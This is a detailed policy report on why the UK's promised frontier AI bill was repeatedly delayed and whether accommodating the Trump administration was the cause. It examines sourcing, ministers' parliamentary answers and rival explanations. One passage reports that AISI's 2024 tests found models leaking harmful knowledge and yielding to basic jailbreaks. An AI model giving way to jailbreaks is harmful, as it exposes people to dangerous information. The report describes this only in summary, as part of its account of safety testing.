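# Was the UK frontier AI bill delayed to accommodate the Trump administration?

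## What was the frontier AI bill, and what is in dispute?

The frontier AI bill was a law that the Labour Party promised British voters in 2024. It would have placed binding requirements on the handful of mostly American companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Labour won the July 2024 general election and its ministers talked about the bill for roughly a year, but they never published a text and had not introduced the bill in Parliament by December 2026. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had held it back to align with the Trump administration, which had taken office the month before. The dispute is over whether that is true and, if so, how much of the bill's history it explains.

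### What Labour promised

Labour's manifesto pledged, in part of one sentence, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI ...", as quoted by Computer Weekly. Britain had no such regulation. The outgoing Conservative government had left existing regulators to oversee the uses of AI in their own sectors and had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading developers, according to an analysis of the manifestos by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

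Two weeks after the election the new government repeated the promise, more tentatively, in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024). A King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills ministers plan to introduce. This one contained a sentence about AI legislation but no named AI bill. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, found nothing about the law's content in the background notes either. As a guide to what the law might contain, they looked to a statutory code that Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had proposed in February 2024. The code would have required companies to share test data with the government, tell it in advance if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight.

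### The short bill

Kyle became secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and his department, DSIT, took charge of the bill. In November 2024 he told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed to be legally binding on leading developers, Tech Monitor reported. DSIT kept the bill until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026).

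He gave a fuller account on 3 December 2024 to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises DSIT. In the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2024), he described two measures. One would put the companies' existing commitments "on to a statutory footing", turning promises into legal duties. Kyle took care to reassure the industry that the content of those commitments would not change. He called them a "voluntary code", then corrected this to the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had named the summits in a Lords debate two weeks earlier as Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and Seoul, in May 2024. The debate appears in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

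The other measure concerned the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. It was part of DSIT, and Kyle wanted to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, with its objectives written into law. He said this was so that no minister, himself included, could play political games with it.

Under the first measure, developers would have to share their most powerful models for testing before releasing them to the public, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a January bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Everything else would stay outside the bill. Kyle promised technology firms that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster's term for a bill to which everyone adds a favourite measure, Computing reported. He told the committee that existing regulators would deal with AI once it was in use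 in their sectors, and that he did not want a law that tried to name every possible use.

Later sections call this narrow plan the short bill. Its outline was clear enough, but in his answers to the committee Kyle did not say how powerful a model had to be to fall under the law, what penalty a company would face for refusing a test, or whether AISI could stop the release of a model that did badly. The last point matters because a duty to submit a model for testing is much lighter than a duty to pass, and the published accounts describe only the duty to submit. Kyle also did not mention the advance notice he had proposed in February.

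### How testing works without a law

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested models since the government set it up in November 2023. Developers give it access to their models, often before release, and its staff test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The staff share their findings with the developer, who decides what to do about them.

In an early exercise in April 2024, the AI Security Institute tested large language models that were already public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the models' ability to act autonomously, and their built-in safeguards. Some models gave out knowledge that could be used to cause harm, and even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded. According to a government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), such findings help companies strengthen safeguards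 and decide how to release a model.

AISI's Testing of frontier models is voluntary. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed in November 2023 to submit frontier models for government evaluation before deployment, according to Jackson (2025) in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026 he told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

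Outsiders have trouble checking how well the other signatories keep their promises. Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and in January 2026 a parliamentary questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The short bill would have made it illegal for a company to decline a test, which today breaks at most a promise.

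### How a government bill comes about

A British government bill usually begins as a policy inside one department. On a contested subject, the department often consults first by publishing proposals, inviting comments for some weeks and then responding to them. The government's consultation on AI and copyright, for example, opened in December 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025. The law does not require this step for most bills, and ministers in a hurry can skip it.

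Drafting comes next, or happens at the same time. The department's lawyers write instructions, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a small team of specialist drafters, turns them into clauses. Meanwhile, the department has to secure parliamentary time for the bill. Parliament works in sessions, which normally last about a year (the one that began in July 2024 ran until spring 2026), and there is never time for every bill that departments want. A Cabinet committee decides which ones go forward. The King's Speech announces most of them, but ministers may introduce others and may fail to introduce some that were announced.

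Introduction, known as first reading, is a formality without debate, but the bill's full text is normally published at that point. Both Houses then debate and amend the bill before it becomes law. A bill that has not passed when the session ends lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over.

The government did not come close to introducing the frontier AI bill. In January 2025 it said that it would shortly publish a consultation on its legislative proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* describes the government as already "drafting an AI bill". But Vallance told the Commons committee on 11 February 2025 that "There is no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like", with a consultation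 to follow (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). If ministers delayed anything, it was a plan at an uncertain stage of preparation, and one can measure the delay only against the dates that they and their colleagues gave.

### The successive target dates

Those dates moved three times. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported the first two moves, relying on Labour sources. By mid-2025, Kyle instead planned a wider law covering both safety and copyright, the comprehensive bill, and he put it off to the next session, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* and Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). When that session opened, the government's programme included no AI bill of either kind, according to Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, and SCL's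 *King’s Speech 2026* (2026).

| Target for introduction | Version | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Christmas 2024 | Short bill | Target moved to summer 2025 | City AM |
| Summer 2025 at the earliest | Short bill | Ministers planned a wider bill instead | City AM |
| Session expected to open in May 2026 | Comprehensive bill | No AI bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 | Tech Monitor, Lewis Silkin |
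| None after 13 May 2026 | None announced | No bill introduced by December 2026 | Jones, SCL |

Kyle's own public target in November 2024 was to legislate in 2025, within the session then under way. That was looser than the target in the first row, and by Kyle's target the bill was not yet late when the Guardian published its report.

### Five explanations

The Trump explanation has four main rivals:

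- The Trump explanation: ministers delayed the bill to avoid friction with the Trump administration or to align with it.
- The growth agenda: ministers had staked their government on economic growth and came to see new rules for AI companies as a threat to investment.
- Company lobbying: AI developers persuaded ministers to postpone the bill or rethink it.
- A wish to differ from the EU: ministers held back so that Britain would look like a lighter-touch place to build AI than the EU, with its broad AI Act.
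- Slow drafting in a crowded Parliament: DSIT had not settled what the bill should contain, and other bills had first claim on the time.

The Trump explanation could be true even if no one in Washington asked for anything, since ministers could have held back because of what they expected the Americans to do. The five explanations can also overlap. For instance, City AM's article links the delay to America's deregulatory stance and to a fear of discouraging investment, particularly from American technology firms. A minister with that fear is thinking about both growth and America, so deciding which explanation it falls under takes some care.

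### What "delayed because of Trump" can mean

People who argue about the bill often treat postponing it, changing its content and dropping it as a single decision. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the short bill had been postponed. The plan that emerged that summer also changed the bill's content. Kyle had promised to keep the bill narrow, but it would now cover copyright, one of the most bitterly contested questions in British technology policy. A wider bill takes longer to prepare, so this change would itself have caused delay, whatever the motive.

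It is harder to establish whether the government has dropped the bill, because governments seldom announce that they have abandoned a promise. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions, and could not confirm the timing of any AI bill. The bill's absence from the next King's Speech is equally consistent with a quiet decision to drop it and with another postponement, and in the summer of 2026 Narayan was still declining to rule legislation out. Different people may have taken these decisions for different reasons, so Trump could account for the missed summer of 2025 and have nothing to do with the copyright plan.

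The word "because" creates a second ambiguity. On the weaker reading, Trump was one reason for the delay, in that ministers saw Washington's likely reaction as a reason to wait. On the stronger reading, the bill would have appeared without Trump. The weaker claim can be true while the stronger one is false. Suppose that in early 2025 ministers were nervous about Washington and also had no draft fit to introduce. Either problem alone would have kept the bill out of Parliament that spring, so the nervousness would have influenced ministers without changing the outcome.

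The stronger claim also has to specify a version of the bill and a date. The short bill by the summer of 2025 is a much more modest prospect than a comprehensive law on safety and copyright by 2026. "Without Trump" could mean a Democratic victory in November 2024 or a Trump administration that did not care how other countries regulated AI. Under a Democratic president, American companies might still have lobbied against the bill, and DSIT would still have had to write it.

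## What did the 2025 press reports say, and how strong is their sourcing?

The Trump explanation for the delay became public through one newspaper article, the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align* (2025), published on 24 February 2025. It reported a new date for the bill, how far the work had got, and a motive for the delay. Much of what people wrote about the delay over the rest of the year goes back to that article, so it matters how many sources each claim had.

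### Who said what in February

All the sources were anonymous and all were from Labour. They did not all vouch for the same things.

| Claim | Whom the Guardian credited |
|---|---|
| Ministers delayed the bill as the government tried to align with Trump on AI | No one in particular ("the Guardian has learned") |
| The bill would not reach Parliament before the summer | Three Labour sources |
| Trump's election prompted a rethink | No one in particular |
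| The bill was in the background, without firm proposals | A senior Labour source, quoted directly |
| A version had existed for months but was now in doubt because of Trump | Another Labour source, paraphrased |
| Ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies | The same source who named Trump, paraphrased |

The new date is well supported, since three people gave it and the bill did not appear before the summer. The motive has much weaker support. Only one of the three is reported to have named Trump, and that person is not quoted directly, so the reporter may have added the causal link.

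The senior source described slippage but gave no reason for it: "They said let's try and get it done before Christmas – now it's summer." Just before these remarks, the paper states, without attributing the claim to a source, that Trump's election had led to a rethink. The quotation can look like evidence for that claim because of where it appears, but on its own it could describe any bill that had fallen behind.

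The paper may have had more than one source for the motive, since reporters often know more than they can attribute, and "has learned" may cover people who would not be quoted even anonymously. But readers can judge only what was printed, and "Labour source" could mean a minister, a political adviser, a backbench MP or a party official. Being briefed on a plan also doesn't mean that the source was present when ministers decided on the delay.

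The source may also have had a motive for talking to a journalist. Someone who had failed to get a bill written could use Trump as an excuse, while a supporter of the bill might have hoped the headline would embarrass ministers into acting. The source could still be right, but these possible motives are a reason to want a second source.

A government spokesperson told the Guardian that ministers remained committed to legislation and would launch a public consultation in due course. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Trump had anything to do with the delay. Press offices respond to true and false stories in much the same way, so the response is little evidence either way.

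The paper's reference to Trump's election doesn't quite fit the timing. Trump won on 5 November 2024, but Kyle was still describing the short bill to MPs on 3 December, and in January 2025 the government was promising to consult on it shortly. If the election itself changed ministers' minds, they kept publicly backing the bill for two months afterwards. A more natural reading is that the rethink came after Trump took office on 20 January and began to undo Joe Biden's AI policies, and that the paper used "election" loosely.

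### Afraid of Washington or afraid of losing investment?

"Because of Trump" could mean two different things. Ministers may have worried that the American government, which disliked foreign rules for American technology companies, might retaliate. Or they may have worried that AI companies might choose to expand in another country. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, so developers could expect lighter rules at home, and a British testing law would look heavier by comparison.

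The Guardian reported that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI firms, and its subheading attributes this to one "Labour source". The paper did not report any fear of tariffs, any threat to trade talks, or any request from Washington for a delay. It mentioned Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration that month, and proposals by Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington, to attract American AI investment, but as context and without linking either to a decision about the bill.

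Here the Trump explanation overlaps with the growth agenda. If the source was right, Trump's return gave ministers more to lose by regulating AI companies, so they could have decided to wait even if they did not care about his approval. "Align" is a poor word for this because it suggests that the government's aim was to agree with Washington, when agreement may have been a by-product of competing for the same companies.

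### Did a draft exist?

The senior source said there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", but the source who named Trump said that a version of the bill had been prepared months earlier. These accounts appear to conflict, and the difference matters because a delay to a finished bill would need a political explanation, while a bill that nobody had written could be late for reasons unrelated to Trump.

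The two statements can both be true if they describe different moments. Officials could have prepared a version of the bill in 2024, and ministers could then have had second thoughts, leaving no agreed proposals by February 2025. Vallance's remark to MPs that there was no bill "at the moment" likewise doesn't rule out an earlier one. The paper wrote that there were "still" no hard proposals, which suggests that there had never been any, but "still" is outside the paper's quotation marks and may not be the source's word.

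"Iteration" is also vague. It could mean clauses written by the government's specialist drafters or a few pages of policy. Some work had been done before Labour took office. In spring 2024, while Rishi Sunak was still prime minister, Bloomberg's sources said that DSIT officials had begun drafting AI legislation and that the bill was at an early stage, according to GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. The source might have meant that early text or a later version of it.

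A rough version of the bill most likely existed in 2024 but was never ready to introduce. The gaps in Kyle's answers to MPs that December also suggest this. If so, Trump's return unsettled a plan rather than stopping a completed bill from being introduced. The word "iteration" in the February report is not enough to show that a completed bill existed.

Labour had been expected to include an AI bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, but bills on cyber security and digital information seem to have taken its place, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer whats next for AI in the UK*. An unnamed technology leader told the Financial Times at the time of a "suspicion" that ministers did not want to upset their "growth narrative". This was an outsider's guess, but it resembles the motive that the Guardian's source described seven months later, and it predates Trump's election by almost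 four months.

### Repetition and independent reporting

Several outlets covered the delay in the days that followed, but their reports are almost certainly not independent confirmations of the Guardian's story. City AM credited "three labour sources" without naming the Guardian. These are almost certainly the Guardian's three sources, because the Guardian had labelled its story an exclusive and City AM gave the same number of sources, the same two dates and a nearly identical line about Mandelson. City AM added comments from two lawyers, but neither discussed why ministers had acted. The trade press and the law firm Lewis Silkin cited the Guardian and had no sources of their own on the motive.

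The closest to independent support came from two Telegraph stories, but they were about other laws. Attenborough (2025), in *Starmer backs down on free speech law*, describes an April 2025 Telegraph report that Downing Street had shelved plans to make technology companies take down fake news because it feared a row over free speech would derail trade talks with Trump. The Telegraph also reported that Downing Street was willing to renegotiate parts of the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content, if the Americans raised it, according to GB News' *Trump tariff threat prompts Starmer to mull over watering down social media*.

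These reports make the Trump explanation more believable, because they describe the same prime minister's office weighing technology rules against relations with Washington. But they apply only partly to the AI bill. The Online Safety Act was already law, and Trump reportedly disliked it because it allows large fines on American companies. The short bill was an unpublished plan to require companies to do what the leading ones had already agreed to do. The Telegraph's stories are also about trade and tariffs, which the Guardian's source did not mention. A government can make concessions on one law to protect a trade deal and delay another for unrelated reasons.

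The Times reported on Kyle's meetings with executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and other technology companies. In an opinion column, Computing's *IT Essentials* treated those meetings and the Guardian's claim as parts of one story. The meetings are better evidence of company lobbying, and they don't show what ministers expected from Trump.

### How the wording hardened

The February article opened by describing the government as "seeking" to align itself with Trump's administration. The online text hardly changed after publication, and the only correction on record replaced "advantaged stage" with "advanced stage". But firmer versions of the claim appeared elsewhere almost immediately.

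The confusion between the two sources began with the paper's own print edition. Eleni Courea's *'No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election* (2025) is the same story as printed on 25 February. Its headline combines the senior source's quotation with the cause given by a different source, so someone who saw only the headline would think one person had said both.

On the same day, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that "fears of a backlash by the new American administration" had "repeatedly delayed" the bill. The Guardian had not reported fears of a backlash or more than one postponement. Computing also changed the timing of the supposed draft from "months ago" to "before Christmas", which made it sound as if the bill had been prepared on schedule and then held back.

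On 6 March, Lewis Silkin first cited the Guardian for indications that the government "may be seeking" alignment, then concluded that the delay reflected "the UK's strategic decision to align more closely with US policies". The firm gave no new evidence for this stronger claim. It quoted Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, who said the government "seems to have changed tack" and sided with "the US and Big Tech". But Holmes was giving his impression, and he was arguing for his own AI bill, which he had just reintroduced in the Lords.

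The biggest step beyond the Guardian's reporting came on 24 March, when Jackson wrote in TechRepublic that ministers were holding the bill back "in an attempt to please the Trump administration", and credited this to the Guardian's "anonymous Labour sources". No source in the Guardian's February article said that ministers wanted to please anyone, and only one mentioned Trump. Jackson also cited circumstantial evidence, such as AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's absence from the Paris summit, but a government preoccupied with growth might have done those things too.

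The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (7 June 2025) repeats the claim in a single sentence of background, without citing a source. It says the short bill was late because ministers were "choosing to wait and align with Donald Trump's administration", out of concern for Britain's attractiveness to AI companies. The paper had new sources for the article, but they spoke about the date of the next King's Speech and about copyright. Newspapers routinely compress their earlier stories in this way. The repetition suggests that the Guardian had learned nothing that made it doubt the February account, but it adds no new source for the claim.

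The June sentence keeps the motive reported in February, that investment was the reason for aligning, which many of the retellings had dropped. In the June article, the Guardian also reported a new delay of at least a year and attributed it to Kyle's plan for a wider bill. The article mentions Trump only as the cause of the earlier postponement. Tech Monitor and others then repeated the June story, so what looked like a large body of reporting by the summer came from two Guardian articles, one of which relied on the other for its account of the motive.

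### What Chi Onwurah knew

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, was the best-placed person to comment on the record. In March 2025 she told the Guardian that most people had understood the bill to be coming soon. She said her committee had asked Vallance about the bill's absence and whether it was "in response to the significant criticism of Europe's approach to AI" from JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk.

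This is a question, and Onwurah did not say that Vallance had answered yes or that anyone in government had privately told her so. Jackson reported her as warning that the delay "may reflect" an effort to align with the United States. That is a fair account of her suspicion, but the article's headline presents the bill as delayed "to Appease Trump Camp", with no "may". Onwurah is a good witness to the expectation that the bill was close, because she chaired the committee that had heard Kyle describe it in December. Like everyone else outside the government, though, she was inferring why it disappeared.

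Her suspicion is still some evidence. As a Labour chair, she had little to gain by portraying her own party's ministers as timid towards Trump, and she praised Kyle and Starmer as champions of technology in the same remarks. She probably would not have raised Vance and Musk if she had been content with the official account.

In February the government said it was refining its proposals to make them "future-proofed and effective". In March, as Jackson quotes its reply to the Guardian, DSIT said they would "incentivise innovation and investment". This slight change may just be a press officer's choice of another stock phrase. If it was deliberate, it fits the worry about AI companies that the February source described, but it has no bearing on whether ministers feared Washington.

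### Commentators for and against

Academics and think tanks had the same newspaper reports as everyone else, plus the government's published documents. Their value lies in how they reasoned.

Critch and Luke, two researchers at the University of Manchester, made the most direct challenge to the Trump explanation early in 2025, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. They called it an "undeniably convenient narrative" and looked for domestic causes. They wrote mainly about Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, but applied the argument to the bill as well. Labour had made growth its first mission from the start. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle had commissioned in the government's first months, recommended keeping an advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions". Ministers also knew that AI companies would be less inclined to invest if Britain regulated models as strictly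 as some had proposed. On this view, ministers were already moving towards lighter regulation without pressure from Trump.

The growth mission cannot by itself explain why ministers cooled on the bill between December 2024 and February 2025, because it was already in place when Kyle was promising the short bill in November and December. Critch and Luke partly explain the change by pointing to poor growth forecasts, which were increasing the pressure, and to the chancellor's announcement of a "blizzard of deregulation". But that pressure was building at about the time Trump returned to office, so the dates alone don't settle whether the bill was delayed to accommodate his administration.

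Critch and Luke also disagree with the Guardian's source less than they appear to. Both accounts describe ministers who feared that regulation would drive AI companies away. They differ over where that fear came from, and Critch and Luke conclude only that American pressure was not the sole cause. They set out to rebut a version in which Britain aligns with the US to avoid tariffs and keep Washington friendly, which is closer to later retellings than to the Guardian's February report. They also describe the bill as delayed "indefinitely", whereas the Guardian had reported a delay until at least the summer.

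Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, ranks the Trump administration's influence first among the forces turning democracies away from AI safety, but argues that it cannot explain the whole shift. His best example is France, which joined Germany and Italy in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, to oppose EU rules for general-purpose AI models. Kraus attributes that reversal largely to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company, and to industry lobbying.

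Kraus mentions Britain's delay in only half a sentence, so the article is not evidence of Kyle's reasons. The comparison is still useful, because if governments retreated from regulation before Trump returned, a retreat in London in early 2025 is not in itself a sign of his influence. Britain differs, though, in that Labour was still promising its law after France had changed course.

Other commentators mostly chose one side without arguing for it. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) said that Trump's return had made Britain more cautious about rules that might soon diverge from American priorities. This is a weaker claim than saying Britain wanted to align with Washington, because a government may wait simply because it is unsure what Washington will do. The think tank also dated the first delays to early 2024, under the Conservatives, so in its account Trump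 increased an existing hesitation.

Hersey (2025), in *The UK's AI plan aligns with both EU and US*, treated keeping both Brussels and Washington happy as a convenient result of a plan focused on domestic growth, rather than the reason for it. A comment from the same news service, MLex, on Trump's state visit that September described Britain as "in no rush to regulate AI anyway". It also said that a memorandum signed during the visit clearly implied closer British alignment with America's deregulatory approach. The word "anyway" implies that ministers would have waited whatever Trump wanted, but MLex made the remark only as an aside.

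Some of the bill's supporters did not mention Trump. In *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (PoliticsHome, September 2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney blamed DSIT for producing neither a bill nor a consultation. As an opposition MP, she could have gained by accusing Labour of giving way to Trump. But she was trying to persuade Liz Kendall, who had just replaced Kyle, to revive the bill, and accusing the government of weakness towards Washington would have been a poor way to start.

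## What reasons did ministers give for the delay?

Members of both Houses repeatedly asked ministers about the frontier AI bill between February 2025 and the end of Keir Starmer's government in July 2026. Ministers explained the delay by saying that a law on AI needed care, and later that talks on copyright had to finish first. One MP asked directly whether Donald Trump's return had affected the bill and did not get a clear answer.

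### "No Bill at the moment"

Science minister Patrick Vallance took questions about the bill from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 February 2025, 13 days before the Guardian's article. The transcript, *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), records that Labour MP Jon Pearce first asked how far the bill had got. Vallance said the government was committed to it, that it would cover only frontier AI, and that he could not give a timeline.

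Pearce then asked whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill and AISI's partnership with its American counterparts. Vallance replied that there was no bill yet, only discussions about what one might look like. He said AISI was "going ahead exactly as it always has". The DSIT official beside him had nothing to add, and Pearce moved on to another topic.

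Vallance's reply answers the question literally, since the repeal could not have interfered with the drafting of a bill that did not exist. But he did not say whether the repeal had affected the discussions, which it could have done just as easily. He may not have known, because Peter Kyle was in charge of the bill and Trump had been in office for only three weeks.

Vallance was also guarded about America in general that morning. When Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, invited him to send a message to American scientists worried about their funding, he began by saying he did not yet know what would happen there. Given his caution about research funding, he would probably have been careful when discussing the bill, whatever had happened to it.

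Onwurah then asked whether Britain would diverge from the EU, whose AI rules had come under attack at the Paris summit that week. Vallance said it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country", because AI was a global field. He said Britain was working with the EU and the US to find rules they could share. In his experience, countries start with different rules for a new technology and harmonise them quite quickly.

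This is the closest Vallance came to giving a reason for waiting. If Britain wants rules that match America's, and America has just scrapped its own, it makes sense to see what replaces them. A minister could think so without wanting to please Trump. But Vallance was answering a question about Europe, and he did not connect the point to the bill's timing. The point also fits the short bill poorly, because companies had made the promises in the bill at international summits, and only the legal force behind those promises would have been unique to Britain.

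Onwurah told the Guardian that her committee had asked about criticism from JD Vance and Elon Musk. If she meant this hearing, she made the question sound more pointed than it was. In the part on AI, Pearce asked about the executive order and Onwurah asked about the EU, and neither named Vance or Musk.

### "Very wrong to try to rush this"

In its reply to the Guardian's report, which City AM also carried, the government said ministers were refining their proposals but did not explain why the proposals needed more work.

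The next questions came after the Guardian reported in June that the bill had slipped by at least another year, and neither minister who answered acknowledged the delay. In a written answer on 23 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Vallance said the government was "developing legislative proposals" for advanced AI and would consult "in due course". Two days later, an MP asked in the Commons when the proposals would arrive. Chris Bryant, another DSIT minister, replied that ministers would introduce them as soon as they had them, according to Westminster Brief.

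Vallance finally gave a reason on 21 July, in a Lords exchange published by Parallel Parliament (2025). Lord Holmes asked for dates for the consultation and the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted Kyle's February warning that criminals and hostile states were already misusing AI, and asked why ministers were not moving faster. Vallance agreed it was urgent but said of the bill, "It would be very wrong to try to rush this." He added that rushing the consultation would lead to mistakes, and that a careful one could give Britain the best regulation in the field.

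That is a fair reason for a long consultation, but a much weaker one for not having started it six months after the government said it would publish one shortly. Ministers had also made the job harder for themselves. Vallance told MPs in February that the bill would be limited to frontier AI, but in July he described a "more widespread AI Bill", which supports the June reports that Kyle had widened the plan. But care over a wide bill cannot explain why the short bill missed its first target, Christmas 2024, because nobody is known to have been planning a wide one then.

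Vallance also called AI "not a domestic but a global issue" that Britain had to deal with alongside "colleagues in the US and in the EU". He was replying to a Conservative peer's question about the EU's AI Act and had said much the same in February, so his mention of the US is limited support for the Trump explanation.

Vallance's reply to Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, gave a clearer sign of where the policy was heading. Colville said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety documentation that leading companies had promised, and asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law, which had been the purpose of the short bill. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and described AISI's voluntary work with the companies, but did not say whether testing should become compulsory.

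### "Any such Bill"

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan became AI minister the same month. On 17 November Holmes again asked for dates, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, answered, according to Parallel Parliament. She declined to speculate about future sessions and referred to "any such Bill", "any consultations" and "any legislation", whereas Vallance had said in July that a consultation was in preparation.

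Another peer, who chaired a society that collects royalties for authors, asked whether the lack of a bill in 2026 would show the influence of big technology companies on the government. Lloyd said it was too early to decide the nature or timing of legislation before ministers had finished their discussions on copyright, according to Westminster Brief, but she did not address the companies' influence. A group of peers was to hold its first meeting on copyright the next day.

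This reason is at least specific, and the talks did take place. But they could delay the bill only because Kyle had decided to include copyright in it. The government did not need to know how AI companies would pay authors before requiring those companies to submit models for safety tests.

*December AI policy update* (2025), from the public relations magazine Influence, says Politico's Tom Bristow was the first to report that the bill looked very unlikely. It adds that Kendall had "all but" confirmed this early in December, though its headline, "AI bill scrapped", is firmer than the text. Kendall was still open to some legislation. *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (Hersey, 2025) reports that she told the Commons committee on 3 December that chatbots might need a new law, because the Online Safety Act might not cover all of them.

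### How the exception disappeared

By 2026 ministers' standard answer was that existing regulators should deal with AI at the "point of use", meaning when somebody applies it to a task such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. Vallance had already used the phrase in February 2025, when he told MPs that most AI should be regulated that way but that frontier models were the exception and needed a law.

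Vallance's written answer of June 2025 had the same two parts, a general rule that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use and an exception, for which he mentioned legislative proposals and a consultation. Narayan reused much of it on 23 February 2026, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. He repeated that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, and he repeated the promise to strengthen those regulators. But he left out the legislative proposals and the consultation. He instead mentioned AISI's research and said the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed".

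| Date | Minister | On a law for frontier AI | On a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vallance | Committed to a bill limited to frontier AI | "In due course" |
| 23 June 2025 | Vallance | Developing proposals | "In due course" |
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | Looking at a wider AI bill | In preparation |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd | Could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill" | Would update Parliament on "any consultations" |
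| 23 February 2026 | Narayan | No mention | No mention |
| 3 March 2026 | Kendall | Case by case instead of an overall duty in law | No mention |
| 4 June 2026 | Lloyd | Regulation at the point of use | Gave no date when a peer asked |

Narayan had been moving toward this position since the winter. On 18 December he wrote that AI was "already regulated in the UK" and that the government would act where existing laws were not enough (Parallel Parliament). When asked on 8 January whether DSIT planned a statutory framework for data governance, privacy and copyright, he pointed to the laws that already applied (Parallel Parliament).

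The retreat therefore came between July 2025 and February 2026. Ministers kept promising a law throughout Trump's first six months in office, which counts against the idea that his return killed the bill outright, but not against the idea that it caused a postponement. The timing fits Kendall's arrival better than Trump's return. It also fits the technology memorandum that Britain and the US signed during Trump's state visit in September, so the dates alone cannot show whether the retreat came from a new minister's preferences or a new American deal.

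On 25 February 2026, Narayan gave the fullest defence of the new position in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He argued that governments regulate better when they identify a particular harm. He thought AI was more like the internet than like medicines, which need approval before sale. AISI could examine a model before release by agreement with the developer, and regulators could enforce existing law afterwards.

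Members of the committee challenged this. Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that three regulators had given evidence and that none of them could stop a new AI product from going on sale. He did not dispute it. Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked whether the government had completed an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had not seen one covering AI as a whole, though DSIT had found and acted on a gap in the rules for chatbots. Without such an analysis, a promise to act where the evidence shows a need is hard to rely on.

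Onwurah also asked about AISI's legal status. A year earlier, Vallance had said the government would put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan now said he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform" to improve its access to models. He did not discuss Kyle's reason for wanting the change, which was to stop ministers from playing politics with AISI.

Lord Rook raised rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the US was leading it to neglect other countries. Narayan called America "a very key ally" and listed the other governments he had met. Rook did not ask about the bill, and Narayan did not mention it.

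Kendall was blunter a week later, in the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked whether the government still intended to regulate frontier AI by statute. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, answered first, saying that collaboration with the companies had been "very successful so far". Jones then pressed on whether the plan was to go case by case, without an overall statutory responsibility. Kendall said "Yes" and, a moment later, "That is our approach", but nobody asked her why. Her answer was the clearest sign from a minister that the bill was off the agenda, ten weeks before the King's Speech that left it out.

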